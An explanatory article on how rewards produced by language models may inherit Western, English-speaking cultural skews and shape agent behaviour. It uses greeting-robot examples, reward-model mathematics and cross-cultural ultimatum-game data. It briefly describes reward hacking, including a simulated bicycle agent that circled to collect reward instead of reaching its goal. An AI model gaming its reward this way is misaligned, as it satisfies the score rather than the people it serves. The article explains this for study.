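# Cultural and linguistic narrowness in rewards given by language models

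## Language-model rewards and the human priors in them

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Traditionally, people supplied the score by writing a formula or rating the system's behaviour. In the 2020s, developers began using language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce it. These models learn from very large collections of human text that over-represent Western, English-speaking and educated people. Their scores may therefore favour the manners and values of such people, even in places where others prevail.

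### Agent, policy and reward

A household robot that opens the door to a guest has to choose a greeting. It can bow, hold out a hand, press its palms together, hug the guest or just say hello. The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, usually a neural network that takes in what the robot sees and hears and gives each possible action a probability. After the greeting, the robot receives a reward, say 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. Training then adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded greetings more likely when a similar guest arrives.

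Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal formally. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s is the situation at step t, a is the action the agent takes in it, and R is the reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the rule that collects the most reward on average over the whole visit. The guest's preferences affect the choice of rule only through R. If R gives every handshake 1 and every bow 0, a well-trained robot shakes hands with every guest.

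Greetings follow social norms, a society's shared expectations about which behaviour is appropriate in which situation. *S.E.A.G.R* (2026), a design for a greeting robot, notes that a bow is common in Japan, many people in India use the Namaste gesture, and people in many Western settings expect a handshake. Designers can try to write such norms down. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) describes a system that took gestures and words from video and text, linked them to cultural factors using probabilities from the social-science literature, and corrected the links with a questionnaire after each meeting. This is feasible for greetings because there are few of them, but it is much harder to imagine for everything else a household robot does.

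### Why designers turn to language models

Most of what people want from a machine is hard to write as a formula. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one will often give high scores to behaviour that satisfies nobody, a failure known as reward hacking. Vaguer goals are even harder to specify. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) imagine a new employee who wants an agent to negotiate a salary in a "versatile" way, and point out that versatility has no obvious formula. People could score every attempt by hand, but the 2017 paper describes this as impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

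A language model offers a way round both problems because it already encodes many expectations about the world and people. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that must open a locked door. When it first finds a key, it does not know that keys are useful for doors, though any person would. The paper proposed drawing on "the collective high-level knowledge humanity has recorded on the Internet". Kwon and colleagues similarly credit language models with "meaningful commonsense priors about human behavior". Both phrases treat humanity as a single source, which is reasonable for keys and doors but much less so for greetings, because they vary between cultures.

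### Three forms of language-model reward

A language-model reward is a training score that a language model, or a model of both images and language, gives to an agent's behaviour. It comes in three main forms.

The simplest source of language-model rewards is the prompted judge, a general language model that scores behaviour according to written instructions, without further training. Kwon and colleagues used one to train several agents, including a player in a bargaining game. Each prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's wish, an account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether the behaviour met the wish. A small program converted the model's yes or no into 1 or 0, and the agent learned from that number. For a household robot, the wish might be "greet guests politely" and the account might be "the guest bowed and the robot held out its hand", in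 which case the reward depends on the model's judgement of whether that was polite.

In an experiment with simple two-player games, Kwon and colleagues named a well-known aim, such as equal pay-offs or the greatest total, gave no examples, and asked the model to define the aim before picking the outcomes that met it. The model defined three of the four aims correctly and got the fourth, Rawlsian fairness (making the worst-off player as well off as possible), partly right. Its picks were free of errors 61% of the time on average, compared with 19% when the prompt named no aim. The model was a version of GPT-3, long since overtaken, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the user still supplies a word and the model still supplies its meaning. That is a bigger problem for a word like "polite", which lacks the kind of definition anyone can check that "equal pay-offs" has.

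Developers also use prompted judges to compare two answers from a chatbot. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a widely used prompt for this purpose, which instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to be as objective as possible. Several of these criteria require standards that the prompt doesn't supply, so the judge has to use its own.

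A reward model, by contrast, is a language model that developers train further on people's choices, so that it outputs a score. The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. Developers start from an existing language model, the base model, and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

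$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt and the two y's are the responses. In the formula, the probability that a person prefers the first response depends on how far its score exceeds the second's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As the textbook notes, only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities.

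The formula gives each response one score and has no term for who is choosing. Suppose 70 out of 100 labellers prefer that the robot shake hands and 30 prefer that it bow. The best-fitting scores put the handshake ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The 30 affect the size of that gap, but an agent that always picks the highest-scoring response will shake hands every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that this kind of reward learning can behave like a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for merging many people's preferences into one ranking. If the prompt mentions where the guest comes from, the model can score the greetings differently for different guests, provided that the labelled pairs or the base model contain that difference.

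The labels need not come from people. Klissarov and colleagues had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compare pairs of short messages from the dungeon game NetHack, and then fitted a reward to its choices with the same formula. An agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. A language model's expectations can evidently guide an agent effectively without human raters.

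For robots, developers often use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP, which turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare. The reward was the similarity between an image of the current scene and a sentence describing the goal. Newer systems grade a whole video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models grade 2,831 recordings of real robots from 1 to 5 according to how far the robot had got with its task. No model did well across all the tasks. In separate simulations, more accurate reward models produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83, which is good evidence that the quality of a reward affects behaviour. But the simulated tasks were about handling objects, where people everywhere would agree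 on what success looks like, as they would not for a greeting.

### What a human prior is, and how it can be narrow

In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the data. By analogy, a language model's human prior is the set of expectations it has learned from its training data about what people do, want and approve of. The idea of using such expectations predates today's chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) observed that commonsense priors help people learn quickly in new surroundings, and suggested that agents might acquire some of these priors from language, which reflects them. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), Du, Watkins and colleagues applied the idea by rewarding agents for reaching goals that a language model had suggested. The method needed no human in the loop, and they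 described the resulting behaviour as "human-meaningful".

Much of a human prior, such as the expectation that keys open doors, is harmless because it holds across cultures. The expectation that a guest wants a handshake holds in fewer cultures. The model learns both from the same text, and a single reward number doesn't show which kind of expectation produced it. The prior can be narrow in its knowledge, values or handling of language.

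A model is narrow in knowledge when it lacks information about a custom. If the Namaste gesture was rare in its training data, it may interpret a robot with its palms together as praying and give the greeting a low score. This is the easiest problem to fix, at least in principle, because a sentence in the prompt can explain the custom.

Narrowness in values is different, because a model can represent every custom accurately and still favour one group's standards. It might classify a deep bow to an elderly guest as correct in that guest's society, yet score a relaxed first-name welcome higher because it rates friendliness above deference. More facts would not correct this, and careful labelling does not necessarily do so either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same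 preference data, starting from different companies' base models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, one gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the other to variations of "Freedom". This difference does not line up neatly with any two societies, but it shows that a reward model can get its values from somewhere other than its labels.

In the remaining kind, which concerns language, the model scores the same content differently depending on its language or dialect. If two robots offer a guest the same welcome, one in standard American English and the other in Swahili or a regional dialect, the model might give the second a lower score. This can happen even when the model has learned the local custom and does not penalize it.

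### WEIRD people

The over-represented group is usually called WEIRD, an acronym from psychology for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the term in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, which criticised behavioural scientists for making claims about all humans after studying very few kinds of them. Henrich and colleagues cited a survey of leading journals in six branches of psychology, covering 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, which held 12% of the world's population. They calculated that a randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

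Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued that WEIRD people are frequently outliers, even in something as basic as visual perception, so a narrow sample of them is a poor guide to people in general. Their 2009 manuscript describes a 1960s study that measured the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, in 16 societies. The illusion was strongest in American undergraduates, who saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The study's researchers suspected that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among the square corners of modern buildings.

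Such differences may not go very deep. Henrich and colleagues themselves expected people in all societies to share a good deal of their basic psychology. In a published reply, *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) accepted the complaint about sampling but suggested that the results of economic games may vary more because people read the situation differently than because their minds differ. A language model's unusual answer may likewise reflect either an unusual value or a different reading of the question.

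A skew in psychology's samples also does not prove a skew in a language model's training text. There is still reason to expect both because, as Atari, Xue and colleagues note in *Which Humans?*, people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to be online and to have writing that is easy for AI companies to obtain, while English dominates language technology.

### The chain of claims

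The worry about language-model rewards is really four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. Language models are skewed: their judgements fit WEIRD, English-speaking people better than they fit others.
2. Rewards that come from these models inherit the skew.
3. Agents that train on the rewards act on it.
4. The resulting behaviour matters to people elsewhere.

A skew at any stage can fail to carry over to the next. A chatbot's answers to a questionnaire may show a skew that disappears once the prompt says that the guest is Japanese. A skewed base model may still yield a fair reward model if the preference pairs are numerous and varied enough to override the initial skew.

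A skewed reward does not always change what an agent does, because only differences in reward matter, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a reward model takes two points off every greeting in Swahili. A robot that always speaks Swahili to a particular guest loses two points whichever greeting it picks, so the penalty doesn't affect its choice. But if the robot can choose its language, the penalty will push it towards English.

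The last claim is about people, so measuring a model cannot settle it. A guest in Kyoto may see the robot's outstretched hand as an insult, a harmless foreign habit, or roughly what they expect from a robot.

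## How a skewed reward changes what an agent does

A skewed reward changes an agent's behaviour only through training, which can reduce the skew, preserve it or amplify it. A short formula gives the effect for the most common way of training language models.

### The policy that training approximates

Developers seldom train for reward alone. They usually start from a base model that already behaves sensibly and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The objective is

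$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \text{base}\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities differ from the base model's. It is zero when they are identical. As Christian and colleagues note, exactly one policy solves this problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\text{base}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta \cdot r(x,y)\big)$$

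As in the Bradley–Terry formula, x is the prompt, y is a response and r(x,y) is its reward. The term base(y|x) is the probability of that response before reward training. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The remaining symbol, β, is the optimisation pressure, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the "tilt strength". At β = 0 the policy is simply the base model, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. (Many papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that small values mean strong pressure.)

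For any two responses A and B, Z cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\text{base}(A)}{\text{base}(B)} \times \exp\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

So there are two places for a cultural skew to enter: the base model's habits and the gap in reward.

The formula is exact only if training finds the best possible policy, the network can represent any set of probabilities, and the reward stays fixed, so it only approximates the result of real training. It also treats the response as a single choice. For a robot that takes many actions in a row, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that replaces r with the reward the robot can expect to collect from each action onwards.

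### From a majority to near-unanimity

Suppose 80% of labellers prefer a handshake as a greeting and 20% prefer a bow. The Bradley–Terry model then fits a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the base model uses both greetings equally often, the trained policy's odds of a handshake over a bow are exp(β ln 4) = 4^β.

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
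| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the labellers' split, and at β = 3 it almost never chooses the bow. But the labellers only picked the greeting they liked better. None of them judged the bow wrong, and the 80% who preferred the other greeting may have found the bow acceptable.

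*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works through the same 80/20 split and reports that developers typically choose values equivalent to a β between 10 and 100, so the settings above are not extreme. In that range, even a tiny majority can dominate. A 51% majority produces a reward gap of only 0.04, which gives its greeting a 60% share at β = 10 but 98% at β = 100. With no penalty, that share rises to 100%, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out.

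The reward multiplies the odds the base model already gives each greeting. If the base model shakes hands 90% of the time, the odds after training at β = 1 are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, so the handshake's share is 97%, compared with 80% from an even start. Labellers who like both greetings equally would not restore the balance. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two responses earn the same reward, training keeps the base model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β.

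Training on reward alone may not preserve even that ratio. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) found that when two outcomes are equally good and both better than the alternatives, each update favours the one the policy already produces more often, so an accidental lead keeps growing. In their test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard training method settled on just one.

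Lowering β does not always help, because weak pressure preserves the base model's skew. If a base model shakes hands 99% of the time and 80% of labellers prefer a bow, the policy still shakes hands 96% of the time at β = 1, and bowing only becomes more common than shaking hands at about β = 3.3. Strong pressure, however, eliminates whatever the minority of labellers preferred.

Favouring the majority can help when raters disagree by mistake. Slocum and colleagues mention a widely used set of preference pairs in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that is probably noise. If the 20% who chose the bow had clicked the wrong button, a policy that shakes hands 98.5% of the time would be an improvement on the raw data. But the formula treats mistakes and differences in custom the same way. Halpern and colleagues describe the common practice of replacing split votes with the majority's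 choice before fitting the reward, which also erases this distinction because an 80/20 split then looks the same as a unanimous one.

Both Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues propose changes to the penalty that let the policy choose each option about as often as labellers prefer it. Xiao and colleagues tested theirs on two small language models and brought the models' choices 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences, by their own measure. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a compromise between standard training and exact proportionality, because quality fell when they pushed diversity too far. Even exact proportionality would be odd for manners, because if a fifth of guests want a bow, a robot that bows to a random fifth will mostly bow to guests who don't want one.

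### Hidden context

The robot needs to know which guests expect a bow, but the reward may be computed without that information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for any information that affects people's judgements but is not available to the reward model, such as the labeller's society. A person's satisfaction is u(a, z), where a is the greeting and z is the hidden context, but the reward has to be a function of a alone, so it is some aggregate over all the values of z.

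Siththaranjan and colleagues proved which aggregate it is. A reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another option:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \succ b)$$

With two greetings this amounts to a majority vote, but with three the result can be a compromise. Suppose 40% of labellers like a handshake best, a spoken hello second and a bow least, 35% have the reverse order, and the other 25% prefer the hello, then the handshake, then the bow. The hello beats the handshake with 60% of labellers and the bow with 65%, so its Borda count is the average, 62.5%. The handshake gets 52.5% and the bow 35%. The hello therefore gets the highest reward, although only a quarter of the labellers like it best. Halpern and colleagues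 describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. A bland greeting may be the right choice for a robot that knows nothing about its guest, but it is the wrong one in a town where everyone bows.

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the 80/20 split, the majority might rate the handshake 5 out of 10 and the bow 4, while the minority finds the handshake offensive and rates it 0, against 10 for the bow. The bow then has the higher average, 5.2 to 4.0, but the handshake's reward is still higher by ln 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less,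 which does great harm to the few who need it.

The problem persists when people choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, standard reward learning weights each person's preferences by the variance of that person's choices. It therefore gives the least weight to people who feel strongly about a custom. Someone who would pick the same option 95% of the time has a weight of less than 0.05, compared with 0.25 for someone equally likely to pick either option.

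More labels of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average ratings from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The reward does rank options by their average ratings if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This is a fair assumption for random slips but not for customs, because the people who like the bow often dislike the handshake. Asking each labeller for two comparisons instead of one can help. According to work that Halpern and colleagues review, two are enough, under certain conditions, to work out what types of labeller there are and how common each is.

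The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen options and a reward that can give each option any score. Real reward models share their parameters across all responses, which restricts the scores they can give. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward with this restriction can rank two responses the wrong way round even when every labeller agrees on which is better.

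Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on preference pairs from two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The visible text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the two groups separately, but only 53% for the mixture, which suggests that the scores also depended on something outside the text. In the best case, ranking answers by the low end of their range also reduced how often the reward preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 25% to 13%. This kind of reward could flag the handshake as divisive but not identify which guests mind it.

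If the prompt names the guest's society, the model can take it into account, but the outcome then depends on how accurately the model judges that society.

### Compression

A model may know that societies differ but underestimate by how much. This is compression: the model's estimates of the differences between societies are smaller than the differences measured among people. A simple version pulls every local judgement towards the average across societies:

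$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + k \times (\text{local approval} - \text{average})$$

With k = 1 the model is accurate, and with k = 0 it treats every society as average. The table uses made-up ratings of three greetings, from −2.5 (strong disapproval) to 2.5 (strong approval), to show how k = 0.5 halves the differences. Researchers estimate the real compression by giving the same questionnaires to models and people.

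| Greeting | Average across societies | Local approval | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Bow | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Nod | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The robot receives a positive reward for the handshake, even though local people disapprove of it. Suppose its only alternative is to do nothing, for a reward of 0. At β = 10, starting from even odds, the robot shakes hands 73% of the time. If the reward equalled local approval, it would do so only 5% of the time. The model would need to preserve at least 62.5% of the difference between societies to avoid getting the sign of the reward wrong.

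If the robot can also bow, the same error does little harm. The bow's estimate is too low and the handshake's is too high, but the bow still comes out ahead, as it should. Compression doesn't affect a robot that always takes the best-scoring action as long as the order of the available actions stays the same. For two actions, the estimated gap is

$$k \times (\text{local gap}) + (1-k) \times (\text{average gap})$$

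The order can change only if the local ranking and the average ranking disagree. With k = 0.5, the average gap must also be larger than the local gap. The average gap between the handshake and the bow is 0.2 and the local gap is 1.4, so their order doesn't change. The average gap between the handshake and the nod is 0.6 and the local gap is 0.4, so the model ranks the handshake higher, although local people prefer the nod.

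Even when compressed rewards still rank the actions correctly, a policy that makes some random choices will choose the better action less often. At β = 3 the robot should choose the bow over the handshake 98.5% of the time, but with compressed rewards it does so only 86% of the time. Stronger pressure reduces this kind of error, although it made things worse in the 80/20 example.

If an agent acts repeatedly, a skewed reward has to preserve the order of whole sequences of actions to leave the agent's behavior unchanged. A reward of +0.1 for each handshake is small, but a robot that shakes hands forty times in one visit collects +4, which can change which sequence ranks highest.

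### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Klassen (2016) describes a real example from 1998 in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back therefore earn a net 1 point, so circling forever earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

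The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and adds the following to the task reward for a move from s to s′:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

As before, γ discounts later rewards. If each step forward raises the potential by 3 and γ is 1, each step back now costs an extra 3 points. The bicycle loses 2 points by going forward and back, as it would have done without any hints. Over an episode of T steps the intermediate potentials cancel:

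$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that, for tasks of fixed length, this shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same constant. The shift therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies, whether or not there is a penalty for moving away from the base model.

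A language model's human prior can supply the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had a small vision-language model compare pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and turned its preferences into a potential between 0 and 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Many of the labels were wrong, but the robots still learned faster than they did without the potential. Wrong labels in this set-up slow learning but don't change which policy is best. For the greeting robot, a potential that favours scenes with an outstretched hand would add points when the robot extends its hand and subtract them by the end of the visit.

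The guarantee requires that the shaping term use the same discount factor as the task, that the potential of final states be zero, and that the potential depend on the state alone, because a bonus attached directly to an action would not cancel. Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) states that the standard guarantee no longer directly applies if the potential changes along with the policy, while Müller and Kudenko rely on a 2012 proof that the guarantee survives such changes. Both can be right, since the 2012 proof requires the shaping term to have a particular form at each moment and does not cover arbitrary changes.

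Most language-model rewards do not meet these conditions. According to Ng and colleagues, any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its own rewards, written by a language model, are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy because they leave out the discount and include extras such as penalties for standing still. Müller and Kudenko make the same criticism of the NetHack reward that Klissarov and colleagues trained from Llama 2's preferences.

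The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which a real agent may never reach. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. An agent whose training ends early may still be influenced by those estimates. If the task reward is the same for a bow and a handshake, both are optimal with or without shaping, and the initial estimates may determine which one the agent chooses. A designer also can't use this method to teach manners, because it cancels the lasting influence of good advice as well as bad.

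### A task reward that outweighs the prior

Designers can also add the language model's score directly, with a weight w, and rely on the task reward to dominate:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} + w \cdot r$$

For example, a robot might earn 10 task points for asking visitors for an entry code, as its job requires. The language model scores the question −2 for rudeness and scores waving the visitor through +2. At w = 1, this 4-point difference is smaller than the 10 task points, so the robot still asks. It would stop asking only if w rose above 2.5.

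In general, the prior cannot change which policy is best if that policy's lead in task reward is greater than w times the largest difference the prior could make over a whole episode. This guarantee requires a bounded score and a limit on how often the agent can collect it. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, one score can make a difference of up to 5 points, but ten scores can make a difference of 50, enough to overturn a lead of 10. An agent that has not reached the best policy may still sometimes follow the prior instead of the task reward.

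A small weight on the language model's reward can keep it from changing the agent's choice only if the task reward is already higher for one action than for the others. This is often true when the actions differ in safety or success, but seldom when they differ only in manners. A guest gets through the door whether a robot bows or shakes hands, so both greetings earn the same task reward. If the robot always picks the action with the highest total reward, the language model's reward determines the greeting even at a weight of 0.01.

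## Experiments with people: fairness across societies

The more people's standards differ, the more harm a skewed reward can do. It is easier to measure how much standards differ for dividing money than for greetings, since there is no natural scale from a bow to a handshake. Economists have long used a simple bargaining game to find out which divisions people will accept, and Kwon and colleagues later used a language model's rewards to train an agent to play it.

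### The Ultimatum Game

Two strangers have $100 to divide. One of them, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even $1, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more.

University students rarely play this way. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report that students most often offer half, that their offers average 40% to 45%, and that responders refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income changes little. A refusal costs the responder real money, so it is stronger evidence of what people find unacceptable than an answer to a questionnaire.

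Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo played the ultimatum game much the same way, so it seemed the results might hold for people everywhere. The first clear exception came in 1996 from the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. Joseph Henrich, who later helped coin the term WEIRD, found that they offered about a quarter of the money on average and almost never refused an offer.

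### Fifteen small-scale societies

To find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual, twelve field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. The 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, for at least a day's local wages. In most places, the researchers first checked that the players understood the rules. The table shows the results for nine of the societies.

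| Society | Country | Average offer | Offers refused | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua | Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
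| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Aché | Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

(In Lamalera the researcher showed responders invented offers, averaging 30%, so the refusals there do not relate to the average offer of 57%.)

Average offers in industrialised societies usually fall between 40% and 50%, a much narrower range. Responders varied across societies at least as much as proposers did. More than three-quarters of the offers to Machiguenga responders were below 30%, yet they refused only one. Hadza foragers also received many low offers, but refused 43% of offers of 20% or less. A low average offer therefore does not show that people in a society find low offers acceptable.

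The Au and Gnau also refused offers of more than half, about as often as they refused low ones. Henrich and colleagues link this to local customs of gift-giving. Accepting a large gift, even an unsolicited one, puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who may later demand repayment at an inconvenient time or as political support. Other groups' choices also resembled their daily lives. The people of Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and divide each catch by detailed rules, and most of them offered half. The Hadza share meat widely, but often reluctantly and for fear of gossip or exclusion.

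In their first report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues suggested that players faced with a strange game looked for a similar situation they knew and acted as they would in it. This is close to Baumard and Sperber's view that people in different societies may interpret the same game differently.

Average offers were higher in societies where people's livelihoods depended more on cooperation outside the family, and in societies with more market integration, meaning how much people bought, sold and worked for wages. The 2005 paper combined market integration with the size of settlements and the complexity of political organisation into a single measure. Together, this measure and cooperation outside the family accounted for 47% of the variation between societies' averages, compared with 68% in the 2001 report. The proposed reason for the market effect is that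 people who trade regularly get used to rules for sharing with strangers.

This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. The researchers ranked the societies by standing in a line and swapping places until each agreed with their neighbours. They also say they cannot tell which way the causation runs. Within most of the societies they tested, people who worked for wages did not make higher offers than people who didn't. A low offer also doesn't necessarily mean that someone is selfish. Henrich later argued in an essay on the website Evonomics that the game measures "market norms", and that people who make low offers to strangers are favouring their families and local networks.

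The procedure also varied between sites, and some samples were as small as ten pairs. But Henrich ran the same version himself in three places and got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche of Chile and 48% from graduate students in Los Angeles. Differences in procedure are therefore unlikely to explain most of the range.

Still, a person's society is only a rough guide to what they will offer, accounting for only about 12% of the variation between individual offers. Offers also differed widely over short distances. In one part of Ecuador, Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%, although the two groups live side by side and intermarry. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40%, compared with 27% in the smaller camps. Adding a country's name to a language model's prompt would not capture any of this variation between individuals, groups and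 camps.

### A language model as judge of a fair offer

Kwon and colleagues trained an agent to play the responder, using GPT-3 to provide the reward. The prompt followed the four-part format described earlier and used examples to show what the user wanted.

To check the model's judgements, the researchers invented five users with exact rules. One user refused anything under 30% of the money and another anything under 60%. A third refused unfair offers below $10, a fourth refused unfair offers below $100, and the last refused anything other than exactly half. The prompt contained either ten examples, each marked as a good or bad response, or a single example with a short explanation, but it never stated the rule.

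With ten examples, GPT-3 did about as well as a small neural network that was trained on the same examples and had no human prior. With one example and an explanation of it, GPT-3 remained accurate, but the small network, which could not use the explanation, got worse. Averaged over all the rules, GPT-3's judgements were right 91% of the time and the small network's 67%. The agents trained with these rewards made the right choice 90% and 67% of the time respectively, so training did not correct the errors in the reward, at least in this simple game.

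When the researchers removed the explanation from the single example, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32% on average and the agent's by about 29%, probably because one example fits many rules. A user who refuses an offer of 20% might have a threshold of 25% or 50%, so the model has to guess, and its guess may depend on its human prior. The paper does not report whether the wrong guesses were too strict or too lenient. The drop shows how much the model needed the explanation, but it does not show that the model used Western ideas of fairness in its absence.

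A threshold that suits one society can be costly in another. An agent trained to refuse anything under 30%, playing as a responder among the Machiguenga, would refuse their average offer of 26% and leave both sides with nothing. The money at stake in Henrich's experiment was worth 2.3 days' wages, so refusing would cost the responder's side about 0.6 of a day's wages and the proposer about 1.7. The agent would have refused at least 16 of the 21 Machiguenga offers, whereas the human responders refused one. Among the Au and Gnau, it would also make the opposite mistake, accepting offers above half that people there turn down. An agent with the 60% threshold would refuse the average offer in all 15 societies.

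This calculation assumes a single meeting between strangers. If proposers learned about the threshold, they might offer more, and a strict agent could then earn its user more than a lenient one.

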